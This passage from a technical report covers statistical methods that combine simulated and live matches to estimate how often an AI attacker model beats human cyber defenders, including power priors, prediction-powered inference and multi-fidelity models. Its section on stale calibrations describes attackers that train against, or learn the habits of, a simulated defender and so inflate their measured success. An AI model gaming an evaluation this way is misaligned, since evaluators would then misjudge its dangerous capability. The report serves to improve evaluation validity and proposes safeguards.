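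A badly designed borrowing rule can do worse. One such rule, tested with a larger adult group, borrowed only when the adult and child response rates matched exactly. Keeping false positives below 5% then meant treating 12 responses as a success but 13, 14 or 15 as a failure.

The same thing happens in the running example. Suppose the evaluator reports that the live success rate exceeds 25% if the posterior probability that it does is above 95%. Without borrowing, this takes 6 wins in 12 matches, and an attacker with a true rate of exactly 25% gets that many 5% of the time. With borrowing worth 10 matches, it takes only 3 wins, and the false-positive rate is 61%. The chance of detecting an attacker with a true rate of 50% rises from 61% to 98%, but only because fewer wins are needed. To bring the false-positive rate back to 5%, the evaluator would have to require a posterior probability of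 about 99.7%, which again takes 6 wins.

A simulator that makes attacks too hard causes the opposite error. If the simulated success rate were 10%, borrowing 10 matches' worth of simulated data would raise the requirement to 8 wins. False positives would be rare, but the chance of detecting an attacker that beats human defenders half the time would fall from 61% to 19%.

The proof applies only to tests. Borrowing can still reduce the typical error of an estimated success rate when the bias is small. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues do not recommend giving up borrowing, but they argue that analysts who want to use outside data have to give up strict control of false positives and judge the design in another way.

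Bayesian statisticians reply that strict control of false positives guards against the worst case, a true rate exactly at the limit, even when that rate is implausible. If good evidence already suggests a higher rate, an analysis that uses this evidence will make fewer wrong decisions on average over the plausible rates. A missed detection may also do more harm than a false positive, because it could put a capable attacker into general use, while a false positive could delay a harmless model's release. An evaluator may therefore reasonably accept more false positives to avoid missed detections.

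In *Bayesian methods*, a team planning a sepsis trial named Tigris uses results from an earlier trial, EUPHRATES, in its prior to raise the chance of detecting a benefit. In exchange, the team openly accepts a false-positive rate above 5%. It says the prior would have no advantage if controlling that rate were the overriding aim.

The Bayesian reply is sound if the prior is justified. Tigris borrows from a trial in which people received the same treatment, but the evidence that a software defender can stand in for a human team is much weaker. Wanting to avoid missed detections does not justify a prior based on simulated runs either, because the evaluator can instead lower the required number of wins and state the resulting false-positive rate exactly.

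Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider (2022), in *Robust Incorporation of Historical Information with Known Type I Error Rate Inflation*, propose a compromise for studies with a single group, which suits an attacker tested against a fixed limit. The analyst chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and accepts a false-positive rate of

(1 − w) × standard rate + w × rate with the full prior.

In the example with a 25% limit, the standard false positive rate is 5%, and the rate with a prior worth 10 matches is 61%. Giving the second rate a weight of 0.1 allows a false positive rate of about 11%. The weight can also depend on how well the old and new data agree, with a firm upper bound on the threshold to keep false positives below a chosen level.

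With only twelve matches, the false-positive rate changes in large steps. Requiring 6, 5, 4 or 3 wins gives rates of 5%, 16%, 35% and 61%. Giving the simulated runs a weight of 0.1 would therefore leave the requirement at 6 wins, and lowering it to 5 would take a weight of about 0.2.

### Current regulatory guidance

Drug regulators have had to decide how much borrowing to accept. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues cite earlier documents in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognised that strict error control removes most or all of the benefit of borrowing, and allowed for looser control in some cases.

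In January 2026, the FDA published *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, draft guidance on Bayesian analyses that support a trial's main conclusion. The draft is not binding, and the FDA marked it as not for implementation while it collected comments. One of its examples is Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection approved in 2022, whose main trial formally borrowed data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product. In another example, supporting analyses of two diabetes drugs for children borrowed data from trials in adults. FDA reviewers accepted this after concluding that the disease works similarly in children and adults, although it progresses differently.

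*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) explains that, under the draft, sponsors should state their success criteria, justify their priors (especially borrowed ones) and examine in advance how often the design would reach wrong conclusions. An evaluator can do all this before the first live match by fixing the discount and calculating false positives and missed detections for a range of possible gaps.

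Justifying the prior is harder. According to the tutorial review *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*, the key difficulty in practice is how similar the earlier studies are to the new one. Successive versions of one medical device can give substantially different results, and so can the same device at hospitals where doctors have different training. An evaluator who borrows results from runs against software defenders has to justify a larger step, from programs to people, and will usually need results from earlier live matches to do so.

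## Modelling the gap across scenarios with multi-fidelity models

A multi-fidelity model links simulated and live results scenario by scenario, so the evaluator can make separate corrections for large networks or short time limits. PPI and a power prior don't allow this, because PPI corrects the simulated average by a single average gap and a power prior discounts all the simulated runs by a single factor. But a multi-fidelity model requires assumptions about the size of the gap and how it varies, and with only 12 live matches, much of the result depends on them.

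### The Kennedy–O'Hagan model

Engineers often have a slow, accurate simulation program and a fast, rough one. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, showed how to combine a few runs of the first with many runs of the second, using two versions of an oil reservoir simulator as their example. Applied to an intrusion test, their model is

live(x) = b × sim(x) + δ(x).

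Here x describes features of the scenario, such as the number of machines, the type of monitoring and the time limit. The simulated result is sim(x) and the live result is live(x). The scale factor b, usually written ρ, determines how much of a difference between two scenarios in simulation carries over to live matches. The discrepancy δ(x) is the part of the live result that the scaled simulation does not account for, and it can vary between scenarios.

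Kennedy and O'Hagan model sim(x) and δ(x) with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves or surfaces in which nearby points tend to have similar values. The analyst chooses or estimates how widely the values vary and how quickly values at two points become unrelated as the points move apart. If the gap changes slowly with network size, an evaluator can learn a lot from a live match on 30 machines about the gap on 35 machines, but very little about the gap on 300.

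The original model uses the same scale factor everywhere. *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments* (2012) lets the scale factor vary with x, but 12 live matches are too few to estimate how it varies.

The model also assumes that once the evaluator knows the simulated result in a scenario, simulated results from other scenarios add no information about the live result there (*Combining additivity and active subspaces for high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling*, 2024). This assumption can fail in an intrusion test. Suppose the attacker loses all 50 simulated runs with a four-hour limit and wins all 50 with a five-hour limit. Unlike the four-hour result alone, the five-hour runs suggest that the attacker was close to its goal after four hours, so a slightly slower human team might well lose the four-hour match.

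### A version for wins and losses

The formula can produce a chance of winning below 0 or above 1. To avoid this, the evaluator can apply it to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. The log-odds are 0 at a chance of 50%, positive above it and negative below it, with no upper or lower limit. The model becomes

log-odds of live(x) = b × log-odds of sim(x) + δ(x),

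where live(x) and sim(x) are now the attacker's chances of winning against people and against software. Each live match is a single win or loss with chance live(x), and the number of simulated wins follows a binomial distribution with 50 runs and chance sim(x). The evaluator fits all of this together, because the log-odds of a single win, or of 50 wins in 50 runs, are infinite.

If b is 1, δ(x) is the gap on the log-odds scale. A gap of −0.5 lowers a 90% chance of winning to 85%, a 50% chance to 38% and a 20% chance to 13%. Subtracting PPI's average gap of 0.167 from every scenario would give the attacker a negative chance of winning wherever it won only 10% of its simulated runs. That doesn't matter for the average that PPI estimates, but it means the same subtraction can't be used for individual scenarios.

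The evaluator can split the discrepancy into parts with known causes and a remainder:

δ(x) = d0 + d1 × monitoring(x) + d2 × time limit(x) + g(x).

The number d0 is the baseline gap, d1 and d2 measure how the gap changes with monitoring and with the time limit, and g(x) is a Gaussian process for whatever these features don't explain.

This gives the evaluator an estimate for each of the 48 scenarios without a live match. It also helps if the population changes. In the earlier example with 80% busy networks, separate gaps for busy and quiet networks would give the right correction of −0.31 instead of −0.17.

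Separate gaps are much harder to estimate, though. With six live matches on each type of network and a live success rate near 42%, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about 1.2 on the log-odds scale. The difference would have to be about 3.3 for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is roughly the change from a 16% to an 84% chance of winning.

*Uncertainty-aware multi-fidelity surrogate modeling with noisy data* (2024) points out that combining low- and high-fidelity data beats using the high-fidelity data alone only if the discrepancy between them is simpler to model than the high-fidelity result itself. If the gap between simulated and live success rates is nearly constant across scenarios, the evaluator needs to estimate only one number from the live matches. But if the gap varies as irregularly as the live success rate, modelling it is no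 easier than modelling the live results directly.

### How the assumed gap changes the estimate

The simplest version sets b to 1 and uses the same gap in every scenario. In the 12 matched scenarios, the attacker's simulated average is 0.583, or 0.34 in log-odds. Its live average is 5/12, or −0.34 in log-odds, with a standard error of √(1/5 + 1/7), or 0.59. The observed gap is therefore −0.67 in log-odds.

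Before the live matches, the evaluator describes the likely gap with a normal distribution centred at zero with standard deviation τ. Treating the simulated average as known, the estimated gap is

observed gap × τ² / (τ² + 0.59²).

With τ = 1, the multiplier is 0.74 and the estimated gap is −0.50. The live log-odds are then 0.34 − 0.50 = −0.16, or a success rate of 0.46. The table's second column shows, for each prior, the live success rates one standard deviation either side of the simulated average.

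| Standard deviation of the gap prior, τ | Live rates within one standard deviation | Estimated live rate | 95% credible interval | Live matches borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% to 70% | 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.69 | 16 |
| 1 | 34% to 79% | 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.70 | 4 |
| 2 | 16% to 91% | 0.43 | 0.20 to 0.69 | 1 |

The choice of prior changes the estimate by eight percentage points. It moves the bottom of the interval from 0.20 to 0.33 but hardly affects the top, so it matters most to an evaluator who wants to show that the attacker wins at least some minimum share of matches.

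These estimates cover only the 12 matched scenarios. The simulated average for all 60 scenarios is 0.46 in log-odds, and adding the same gaps to it gives probabilities of about 0.54, 0.49 and 0.46. A full model that applied the gap within each scenario would give slightly different figures, because the average of the scenarios' probabilities differs from the probability at their average log-odds.

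The 12 live matches can't show which prior is right, because together they produce a single noisy average gap, which is weak evidence about how large gaps usually are. An evaluator who started with equal probability on the three priors would end with 43% on the narrowest, 35% on the middle one and 22% on the widest. With 100 live matches at the same win rate, the choice of prior would matter much less, and the three estimates would range only from 0.42 to 0.44.

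The centre of the prior matters about as much as its width. If earlier exercises suggested that the software is about 0.5 log-odds easier to beat, the evaluator should centre the prior at −0.5. With τ = 0.5, this lowers the estimate from 0.51 to 0.44.

Widening the gap prior acts like lowering the discount factor in a power prior. On the log-odds scale, one live match has a variance of about 1/(0.583 × 0.417), or 4.1, so a gap prior with variance τ² carries about as much information as 4.1/τ² live matches. Dividing by the 600 simulated runs in the matched scenarios gives discount factors of about 0.027, 0.007 and 0.002 for the three priors.

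Shen and colleagues proved that the match between hierarchical models and power priors also holds when the size of the gap is uncertain. Any prior on the variance of the gap then implies a prior on the discount, and the two analyses give identical results for normally distributed data.

### Telling the discrepancy apart from the simulator's settings

A simulated defender has settings, such as how long it waits before acting and how many alerts it needs before isolating a machine. An evaluator may want to adjust these until the simulated results match the live ones, which engineers call calibration. In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, extended their approach to this problem. With θ for the settings, the model is

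live(x) = sim(x, θ) + δ(x).

For any simulator settings, adding some discrepancy term to the simulator's output makes it match the real system perfectly. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, explains that even unlimited observations of the real system would not reveal the true settings.

Suppose the simulated defender waits ten minutes before acting, and shortening the wait to four minutes would lower the attacker's success rate from 58% to 42%. The evaluator could conclude that human teams react in four minutes and otherwise defend as the software does. Human teams might instead react in ten minutes but make better decisions. Both explanations fit the live average of 42%, but they differ on an attack that takes six minutes, which a team could interrupt under the first explanation but not under the second.

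Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied the problem with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. At low effort, the machine produces 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, but friction lowers this rate as effort rises. The simulator leaves out friction and assumes a constant rate. In O'Hagan's account of the study, fitting this simulator to 11 observations gave a rate of 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 observations the estimate was 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, and with unlimited data it would settle at 0.565. More data therefore reduced the uncertainty but left the estimate well below the true low-effort rate of 0.65.

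Adding a Gaussian process for the discrepancy made the distribution for the rate much wider, but it still missed the true value, and more data did not help. Predictions of the machine's output became accurate within the range of the observations and improved with more data. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true rate only by using realistic prior knowledge of the discrepancy, such as requiring it to be zero at zero effort and to become more negative as effort rose.

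An evaluator can therefore use a calibrated defender to predict success rates in scenarios like those already played, but should not treat the fitted waiting time as a measurement of how fast people react. The evaluator can instead measure reaction times directly from the live match logs and use them to set the wait. The discrepancy then accounts for the other differences between software and people.

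### Scenarios unlike those played live

Live matches are less useful for estimating the gap in scenarios that differ more from those played live. Suppose the 12 matches share a common gap, which the evaluator estimates at −0.50 using the prior with τ = 1. The next table shows how the estimate for a new scenario, in which the attacker wins 60% of simulated runs, depends on the assumed correlation between the gap in that scenario and the gap in those played live.

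| Correlation between the gaps | Estimated gap | Estimated live chance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.71 |
| 0.8 | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.81 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.54 | 0.17 to 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.17 to 0.91 |

As the correlation falls, the estimate returns to the uncorrected simulated result. O'Hagan describes the same behaviour far from the data, where the prediction comes from the simulator alone. He warns that the intervals there, though wide, may still be too narrow.

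Another example from O'Hagan shows how large the error can be when the analyst leaves out the discrepancy. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. O'Hagan fitted a simplified formula to 91 observations, all taken between times 0.1 and 1, and it predicted a peak temperature of 19.4 with a standard deviation of 1.6. The true peak was 12.2, at time 2.2. When the observations extended to time 4, well past the peak, the estimate was 11.9.

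An evaluator who uses two-hour matches to predict the outcome of eight-hour attacks takes the same risk. Over eight hours, analysts may tire, hand over to another shift or call in specialists. Simulated defenders do none of these things, so eight-hour simulated runs cannot reveal their effect. The evaluator has to include some long matches in the live sample or leave long attacks out of the stated population.

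### When a simulated defender makes predictions worse

If simulated results track live results poorly enough, ignoring them gives better predictions than using them in full. Suppose the attacker's simulated and live chances of success have the same variance across scenarios and a correlation of r. Using the simulated chances, corrected for the average gap, gives 2(1 − r) times the mean squared error of predicting the average live rate for every scenario. The simulated chances therefore predict worse than the average when r is below 0.5. At r = 0.3, their mean squared error is 40% higher.

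This r is the correlation between underlying chances, so it is higher than the correlation with individual live matches, which luck reduces. In the earlier example, even a perfect simulator had a correlation of only 0.51 with single matches, so an observed correlation of 0.3 would imply an r of about 0.59 (0.3 / 0.51).

Engineering methods often start from much closer agreement, and *Multifidelity-Augmented Gaussian Process Inputs for Surrogate Modeling from Scarce Data* (2026) notes that many existing methods assume correlations above 95%. Its harder test used an accurate function whose correlations with two cheaper ones were only 64% and 42%. The accurate function was also a nonlinear combination of the cheaper ones, so a standard model with a constant scale factor could not transfer all the useful information from them.

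Biased low-fidelity sources can also lead a method to a wrong solution. *Multi-Fidelity Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization* (2022) tested an algorithm that searched for the best solution to Borehole, a standard engineering problem, using several low-fidelity sources alongside the accurate one. The algorithm converged on a wrong solution when two highly biased low-fidelity sources were included. The researchers had left those two out of their main comparison because they differed so much from the accurate source.

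*Bifidelity Surrogate Modelling* found that, contrary to earlier guidelines, a low-fidelity source can be valuable if it is often accurate locally, even when its overall accuracy is fairly low. A software defender that behaves like people only on small networks could therefore still be useful there. Xu and Sun's selective use of predictions is based on the same idea.

A direct check is to predict each live match with and without the simulation and compare the errors. In the running example, using the raw simulated shares as predictions gives an average squared error of 0.19. Predicting each match from the average of the other 11 live results gives 0.29. The simulation seems to help, but the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the 12 matches do not rule out that it makes predictions worse.

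### Several simulated defenders

An evaluator may have results against three simulated defenders, namely a script, a trained policy and a language-model agent. The Kennedy–O'Hagan model extends to a chain, in which results against each defender are used to predict results against the next, more realistic one, and each link has its own scale factor and discrepancy. The evaluator can estimate the links between the simulated defenders from thousands of simulated runs and needs live matches only for the last link, from the language-model agent to people.

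The chain requires a ranking from least to most realistic, and *Conglomerate Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Process Modeling* (2022) notes that several existing methods share this requirement. Simulated defenders may not have such a ranking. On ADS-24, the policy trained with false and missing alerts was closest to the human average attack cost against Guided Lore but furthest from it against Exploratory Lore. Only five people took part, so chance may explain the reversal, but there is no strong reason to expect the same program to resemble people most closely against every attacker.

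*A graphical multi-fidelity Gaussian process model* (2021) replaces the chain with a graph that shows which sources are simplified versions of which others. In a test with five simulators that could not be ranked, it predicted much better than existing methods. *MFNets* (Gorodetsky, Jakeman and Geraci, 2020) also connects sources in a graph, and accepts noisy results from sources tested on different inputs. It reports errors that can be orders of magnitude smaller than those from a chain or a single source, particularly when data are scarce. Its examples include artificial functions and simulations of physical structures, where the links between sources are probably more stable than those between simulated and human defenders.

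For intrusion tests, a graph might link the script and the trained policy to live results separately, since each has its own weaknesses. But each of these links needs its own scale factor and discrepancy, and the same 12 matches would have to determine them all.

Another option, as with the MAP prior, is to assume that the success rates of the programs and the human teams vary around a common average. Shen and colleagues derived the discount for each data set in such a model. With plenty of runs against each defender and a fixed amount of variation between defenders, three simulated defenders are worth 1.5 times as many live matches as one, and even an unlimited number would be worth only twice as many. The model also shares the MAP prior's weakness, because the programs may all differ from people in the same way.

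### Spreading a budget over several sources

The multiple-source version of PPI avoids the need for a ranking and, with weights fixed in advance, keeps the estimate unbiased. Cowen-Breen and colleagues include a cascade as one special case, in which a cheap source helps to estimate the average of a more expensive one. With n live matches, N further scenarios played against both the language-model agent and the script, and M more played against the script alone, the estimate is

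average of (live − λ × agent) over the n scenarios

\+ average of (λ × agent − μ × script) over the N scenarios

\+ average of (μ × script) over the M scenarios.

As in ordinary PPI, the simulated terms cancel on average if all the scenarios come from the same population.

Suppose the agent's results correlate at 0.5 with live results and at 0.8 with the script's. With 12 live matches and 60 further agent scenarios, the agent alone lowers the variance by about 21% at the best weight. Adding 600 script-only scenarios raises the reduction to only 23%, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the live matches. If the evaluator can run only 20 agent scenarios, the script helps more, raising the reduction from 16% to 20%.

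In the full method, the evaluator first estimates how the sources vary together, using cases that have measurements from every source. The evaluator then solves an optimisation problem to choose how often to run each combination of sources and how to weight the results. Cowen-Breen and colleagues proved that, if the variances and covariances are known, no other method has a lower worst-case mean squared error for the same budget.

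Their experiments used 250 fully labelled cases and compared the method with using the labels alone, one automated rater or all the raters together. The method had the lowest error at every budget they tested. In one experiment, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 model predicted which of two chatbots people would prefer. The more expensive version's ratings correlated no more strongly with human preferences than the cheaper version's, so using it alone was never the best choice.

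A second experiment tested whether a model rates mathematical proofs better when it reasons for longer. Longer reasoning raised the ratings' correlation with the correct labels but did not generally reduce their bias. Similarly, a simulated defender built on a language model might rank scenarios more as people do when it reasons for longer, but still be too easy or too hard to beat overall.

In a third experiment, on the accuracy of biographies, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 94% of the time at large budgets. The shortfall disappeared when the number of labelled cases grew in proportion to the budget. An evaluator with thousands of simulated runs and 12 live matches is much further from that proportion.

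Each program's covariance with live results still has to be estimated from the 12 matches. The method's guarantee against errors in the covariances also weakens when two sources are nearly redundant, as two agents built on the same language model might be. With so few matches, choosing one or two simulated defenders in advance is safer than using the data to weight many.

### Learned surrogates

A learned surrogate is a function trained to predict the live result from a description of the scenario and any measurements that are easy to collect. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) train one on data from many sources, including simulations, earlier versions of the system and tests in other places. They then use its predictions the way PPI uses the simulated share.

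The training data don't have to be matched pairs or come from the target population, but the scenarios in the final estimate must come from that population. The researchers use cross-fitting, as Zrnic and Candès do, to keep the estimate unbiased.

Training can also aim directly for low variance instead of accurate predictions. The PPI correction removes any constant error, so training can focus on errors that vary between scenarios.

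Luo and colleagues tested the approach on three problems.

| Test | Data used to train the surrogate | Target results | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving program moved from the US to Germany | Earlier US results, plus German results | Prediction error on German roads | 15–20% |
| New version of a driving program | 1,000 results from each of five earlier versions, plus results for the new one | 200 simulated drives | 38.4% |
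| Robot arm stacking blocks | 5,000 simulated attempts, plus real attempts | 100 real attempts | Consistent, no single figure given |

The German test also used 86,848 descriptions of driving scenes in which nobody had evaluated the program. In the second test, the researchers had 257 extra scenes, so even a perfect surrogate could have reduced the variance by only about 56%. The 38.4% reduction is equivalent to adding about 125 drives to the original 200. But the test estimated performance in a detailed driving simulator, which stood in for the real world, so the reduction does not measure how well the surrogate would predict real drives.

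The robot test is closer to an intrusion test, because each attempt either succeeded or failed and the researchers could not match real attempts to simulated ones. They trained the surrogate first on the simulated attempts and then on the real ones, to predict success from a picture of the blocks' starting positions. They also photographed 200 real starting positions without running the robot. The variance fell when they split the real attempts into 2, 4, 5 or 10 groups for cross-fitting. It tended to fall further with more groups, because each copy of the surrogate could train on more real attempts.

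For an intrusion test, a surrogate could learn from the simulated share, the number of machines, the type of monitoring and how far the attacker got before the defender stopped it. Results from earlier live exercises would be especially useful, because the surrogate can't learn from simulated runs alone where people defend differently from the simulated defender. If only the current 12 matches were available and they were split into four groups, each copy of the surrogate would train on three groups, or nine matches, compared with at least 50 real attempts in the robot test.

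X4Val estimates an average, but getting a reliable interval for a single scenario is harder. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) developed a method for predicting how well a decision-making program will do from a given starting point, such as a patient at a certain stage of a disease. The method compares real and generated histories that begin from the same point and uses the spread of the differences to set an interval around the generated result. Conformal prediction methods like this one need at least 19 such differences for an informative 95% interval. With 12 matched pairs, the interval would include every possible result.

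## Reusing a calibration for new attackers and reporting the result

An attacker model can be out of date by the time a set of live matches has been organised. AISI estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of cyber tasks leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026, and two later models exceeded that trend. At that rate, after six months of preparation, the attacker's successors would handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. The obvious shortcut is to reuse the calibration, meaning the gap measured with the old attacker, to correct the new attacker's simulated results.

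A new version of the same model can raise the same problem. AISI tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier checkpoint. Chance could explain that difference, but the later checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

### Carrying the gap over

The reused estimate is the new attacker's simulated rate plus the old gap. The true live rate is the same simulated rate plus the new gap. Subtracting one from the other gives

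bias = old gap − new gap.

More live matches against the old attacker don't reduce this bias, because they only measure the old gap more precisely.

Suppose a new attacker wins 85% of its simulated runs in the running example's 60 scenarios and has played no live matches. In the 12 matched pairs, the old attacker won 58.3% of simulated runs and 41.7% of live matches. The evaluator can apply that difference to the new attacker in several ways.

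| What stays the same | Calculation | New attacker's live rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of live wins to simulated wins | 0.85 × 0.417/0.583 | 0.61 |
| Difference in probability | 0.85 − 0.167 | 0.68 |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.73 − 0.67 = 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Ratio of live losses to simulated losses | 1 − 0.15 × 0.583/0.417 | 0.79 |

All four rules reproduce the old attacker's live average exactly, so the 12 matches can't be used to choose between them. Each rule makes a different assumption about human defenders. The first, for example, assumes that human teams stop two in seven of the attacks that would beat the software, however strong the attacker is.

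The gap may also depend on how hard a scenario is, which matters because a stronger attacker finds every scenario easier. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found such a pattern in customer-service tests. They sorted 18 retail tasks by how often an AI agent completed them in five runs with a language model playing the customer, then had people play the customer with the same agent. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time. The gaps at these two levels were therefore +31 and −21 points, but the average gap over all six difficulty levels was only −5, with a simulated average of 50% and a human one of 45.2%.

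Part of that reversal is probably a selection effect. An attacker with a true simulated success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the 0% group were easier than they looked. But if even half the reversal is real, a gap measured when most scenarios were hard for the attacker would be wrong once those scenarios became moderately easy.

Few studies measure the gap for more than one AI system, because testing with people is expensive. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who volunteered information and rarely pushed back. All the human conversations used one agent, GPT-5.2. When the researchers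 repeated part of the study with Gemini 3.1 Pro, they could rerun only the simulated conversations. The ranking of the simulators by realism largely held, but the researchers caution that people might behave differently with another agent. On ADS-24, people faced two attacker configurations, and the difference between the human defenders and the rule-based defender appeared to reverse from one configuration to the other, though only five people took part.

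Reweighting the old matches could in principle correct for the change of attacker. Mandyam and colleagues use this approach to evaluate a new decision-making program with records from an old one. They weight each record by the probability that the new program would have taken the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the old one would have. The ratios for individual actions multiply, so small differences compound. If a live match contains 50 decisions, the match gets a weight of 0.005 if the new attacker is 10% less likely to make each of them, and 117 if it is 10% more likely. One or two matches would therefore dominate the estimate, and reweighting cannot add techniques that the old attacker never tried.

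### What makes a calibration go stale

The most damaging change is an attacker that has trained against the simulated defender. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) describes attackers trained against fixed automated defenders. The researchers trained four times and kept the most successful attacker. Attackers rewarded for progress toward their goal succeeded significantly more often than two scripted ones. No people defended, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to live matches. But choosing the best of four attackers by their results against one defender favours whichever happened to find that defender's weaknesses.

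*The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes the software in which Nyberg and colleagues trained their defenders. Its developers tested several automated defenders against a trained attacker that the defenders had never faced. On average, this attacker reached more of its goals than any other type. A simple attacker that searched the network in a fixed order reached none. The trained attacker seems to have preferred a faster path with fewer steps visible to a defender. Human analysts might also miss the attack, or they might notice it from evidence the simulator leaves out.

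An attacker can also exploit a script's fixed habits without training against it, if it keeps notes between runs or works out the habits during a long run. Suppose the new attacker discovers that the script never blocks backup traffic, and this alone raises its simulated success from 61% to 85%. Human teams do watch backup traffic, so its live rate stays at 42%. The new gap is −0.43, and the reused estimate of 0.68 is 26 points too high. The evaluator should wipe the attacker's memory between runs, ask the attacker's developers whether they used the simulated defender, and keep a second simulated defender private for comparison. If success rises much less against the private defender than against the original, the attacker has probably learned the original's habits.

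Human defenders also change between exercises. Teams learn by playing, and a SOC may acquire AI tools, whose benefit is hard to predict. In the node-guarding game that Aref and colleagues studied, half the participants also saw forecasts computed from a model of the attacker. They did not protect the data reliably better overall, and their lead of 1.5 percentage points in the last ten rounds was well within chance. But with 40 people in each group, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was fairly large (0.63 standard deviations or more).

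Changing the participants can shift the result as much as a new tool might. In the customer-service study, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers. The simulated customers also matched the second group less closely. An evaluator who calibrates with volunteers from banks therefore cannot assume that the gap between simulated and human defenders will be the same for hospital IT staff.

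New monitoring changes what both human and simulated defenders can see. ADS-24 used 586 detection rules from a public repository in addition to its monitoring system's own. Adding rules to such a network could help the human defenders but overload the simulated defender with false alerts, or it could help the simulated defender by revealing attack steps it had missed. The evaluator can't tell which will happen without running new matches.

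The simulated defender may also change if it depends on a commercial language model. Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed and replaced only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rose from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They had considered another model, but its developer had already retired it. An evaluator who loses a simulated defender this way has to repeat the live matches or at least rerun the old attacker against the replacement.

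Updating a stale simulator by hand is also difficult. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulated customer's instructions to correct the differences they had found, asking it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the simulated customer became less excessively polite but expressed uncertainty too often, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The mismatch in agent success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

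### When the attacker wins every simulated run

An attacker that always beats the simulated defender creates a different difficulty. Every scenario then has a simulated share of 1, so the shares no longer show which scenarios are harder. The PPI estimate becomes

live average + λ × (1 − 1) = live average,

whatever the weight. The simulated runs are worth no live matches at all.

Most of the gain disappears before saturation is complete. Suppose the attacker wins all 50 runs in each of 58 scenarios and 45 of 50 in each of the other two. If the evaluator randomly draws 12 scenarios for live matches, the draw misses both of the other two about 64% of the time. The run results then don't vary across the drawn scenarios, so the evaluator can't estimate a correlation or a weight.

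Saturated results do more harm in a power prior, because it uses the simulated win rate itself. If the attacker wins all 3,000 simulated runs but only 5 of 12 live matches, borrowing 10 matches' worth of simulated data adds 10 wins and no losses, which raises the estimated live win rate from 0.43 to 0.67. Carrying over an old gap between simulated and live results also becomes unreliable. A constant difference in probability gives a live rate of 0.83, while a constant difference in log-odds gives 1. Fifty wins in 50 runs don't establish certain success, because they are compatible with any simulated rate above about 94%.

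AISI has had this problem with its set of shorter cyber tasks. Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the limit to compare models, and acknowledges that results under it understate what they can do.

The same handicap can make PPI useful again. The evaluator reduces the attacker's tokens or time in the simulated runs, or strengthens the software defender, until the attacker wins some scenarios and loses others. The live matches keep the full budget. The average gap then no longer measures how realistic the defender is, but the PPI estimate stays unbiased if the evaluator applies the same handicap in every scenario. The evaluator cannot use handicapped runs this way with a power prior.

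### A check with fresh live matches

The most direct way to test a reused calibration is to run a few live matches against the new attacker. The evaluator should draw a new random set of scenarios and recruit teams that have faced neither attacker.

If the evaluator can run only five matches and the reused estimate of 0.68 is right, the attacker has about a 4% chance of winning at most one, so that result would be good evidence against the estimate. An attacker with a true live rate of 20% would win at most one match 74% of the time, but an attacker with a rate of 42%, no better than the old attacker, would do so only 30% of the time. Five matches can therefore reveal a calibration that has failed badly, but they will usually miss one that is about 25 points too high.

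Four wins in five matches fit the reused estimate well but are weak evidence for it, because the exact 95% interval for the win rate runs from 0.28 to 0.99. Five matches are also too few to determine which scale to use when carrying over the gap, since distinguishing a live win rate of 0.68 from one of 0.74 would take more than 450 matches.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar approach for customer-service agents. Researchers would compare many agents in simulation, then repeat a smaller set of tasks with people and report whether the ranking of the agents and the main conclusions hold. The smaller set should cover each domain and include easy and hard cases. A simulation can rank agents correctly even if it misstates all their success rates by a similar amount, so it may be good enough to choose the strongest of several attackers even when it can't estimate how often that attacker would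 succeed.

### Sharing gaps across several attackers

After testing several attackers, an evaluator can use the earlier gaps as partial evidence about the next one. Prediction-powered adaptive shrinkage, the method Li and Ignatiadis developed for many related averages, starts with a tuned PPI estimate for each attacker and moves it toward that attacker's own simulated average:

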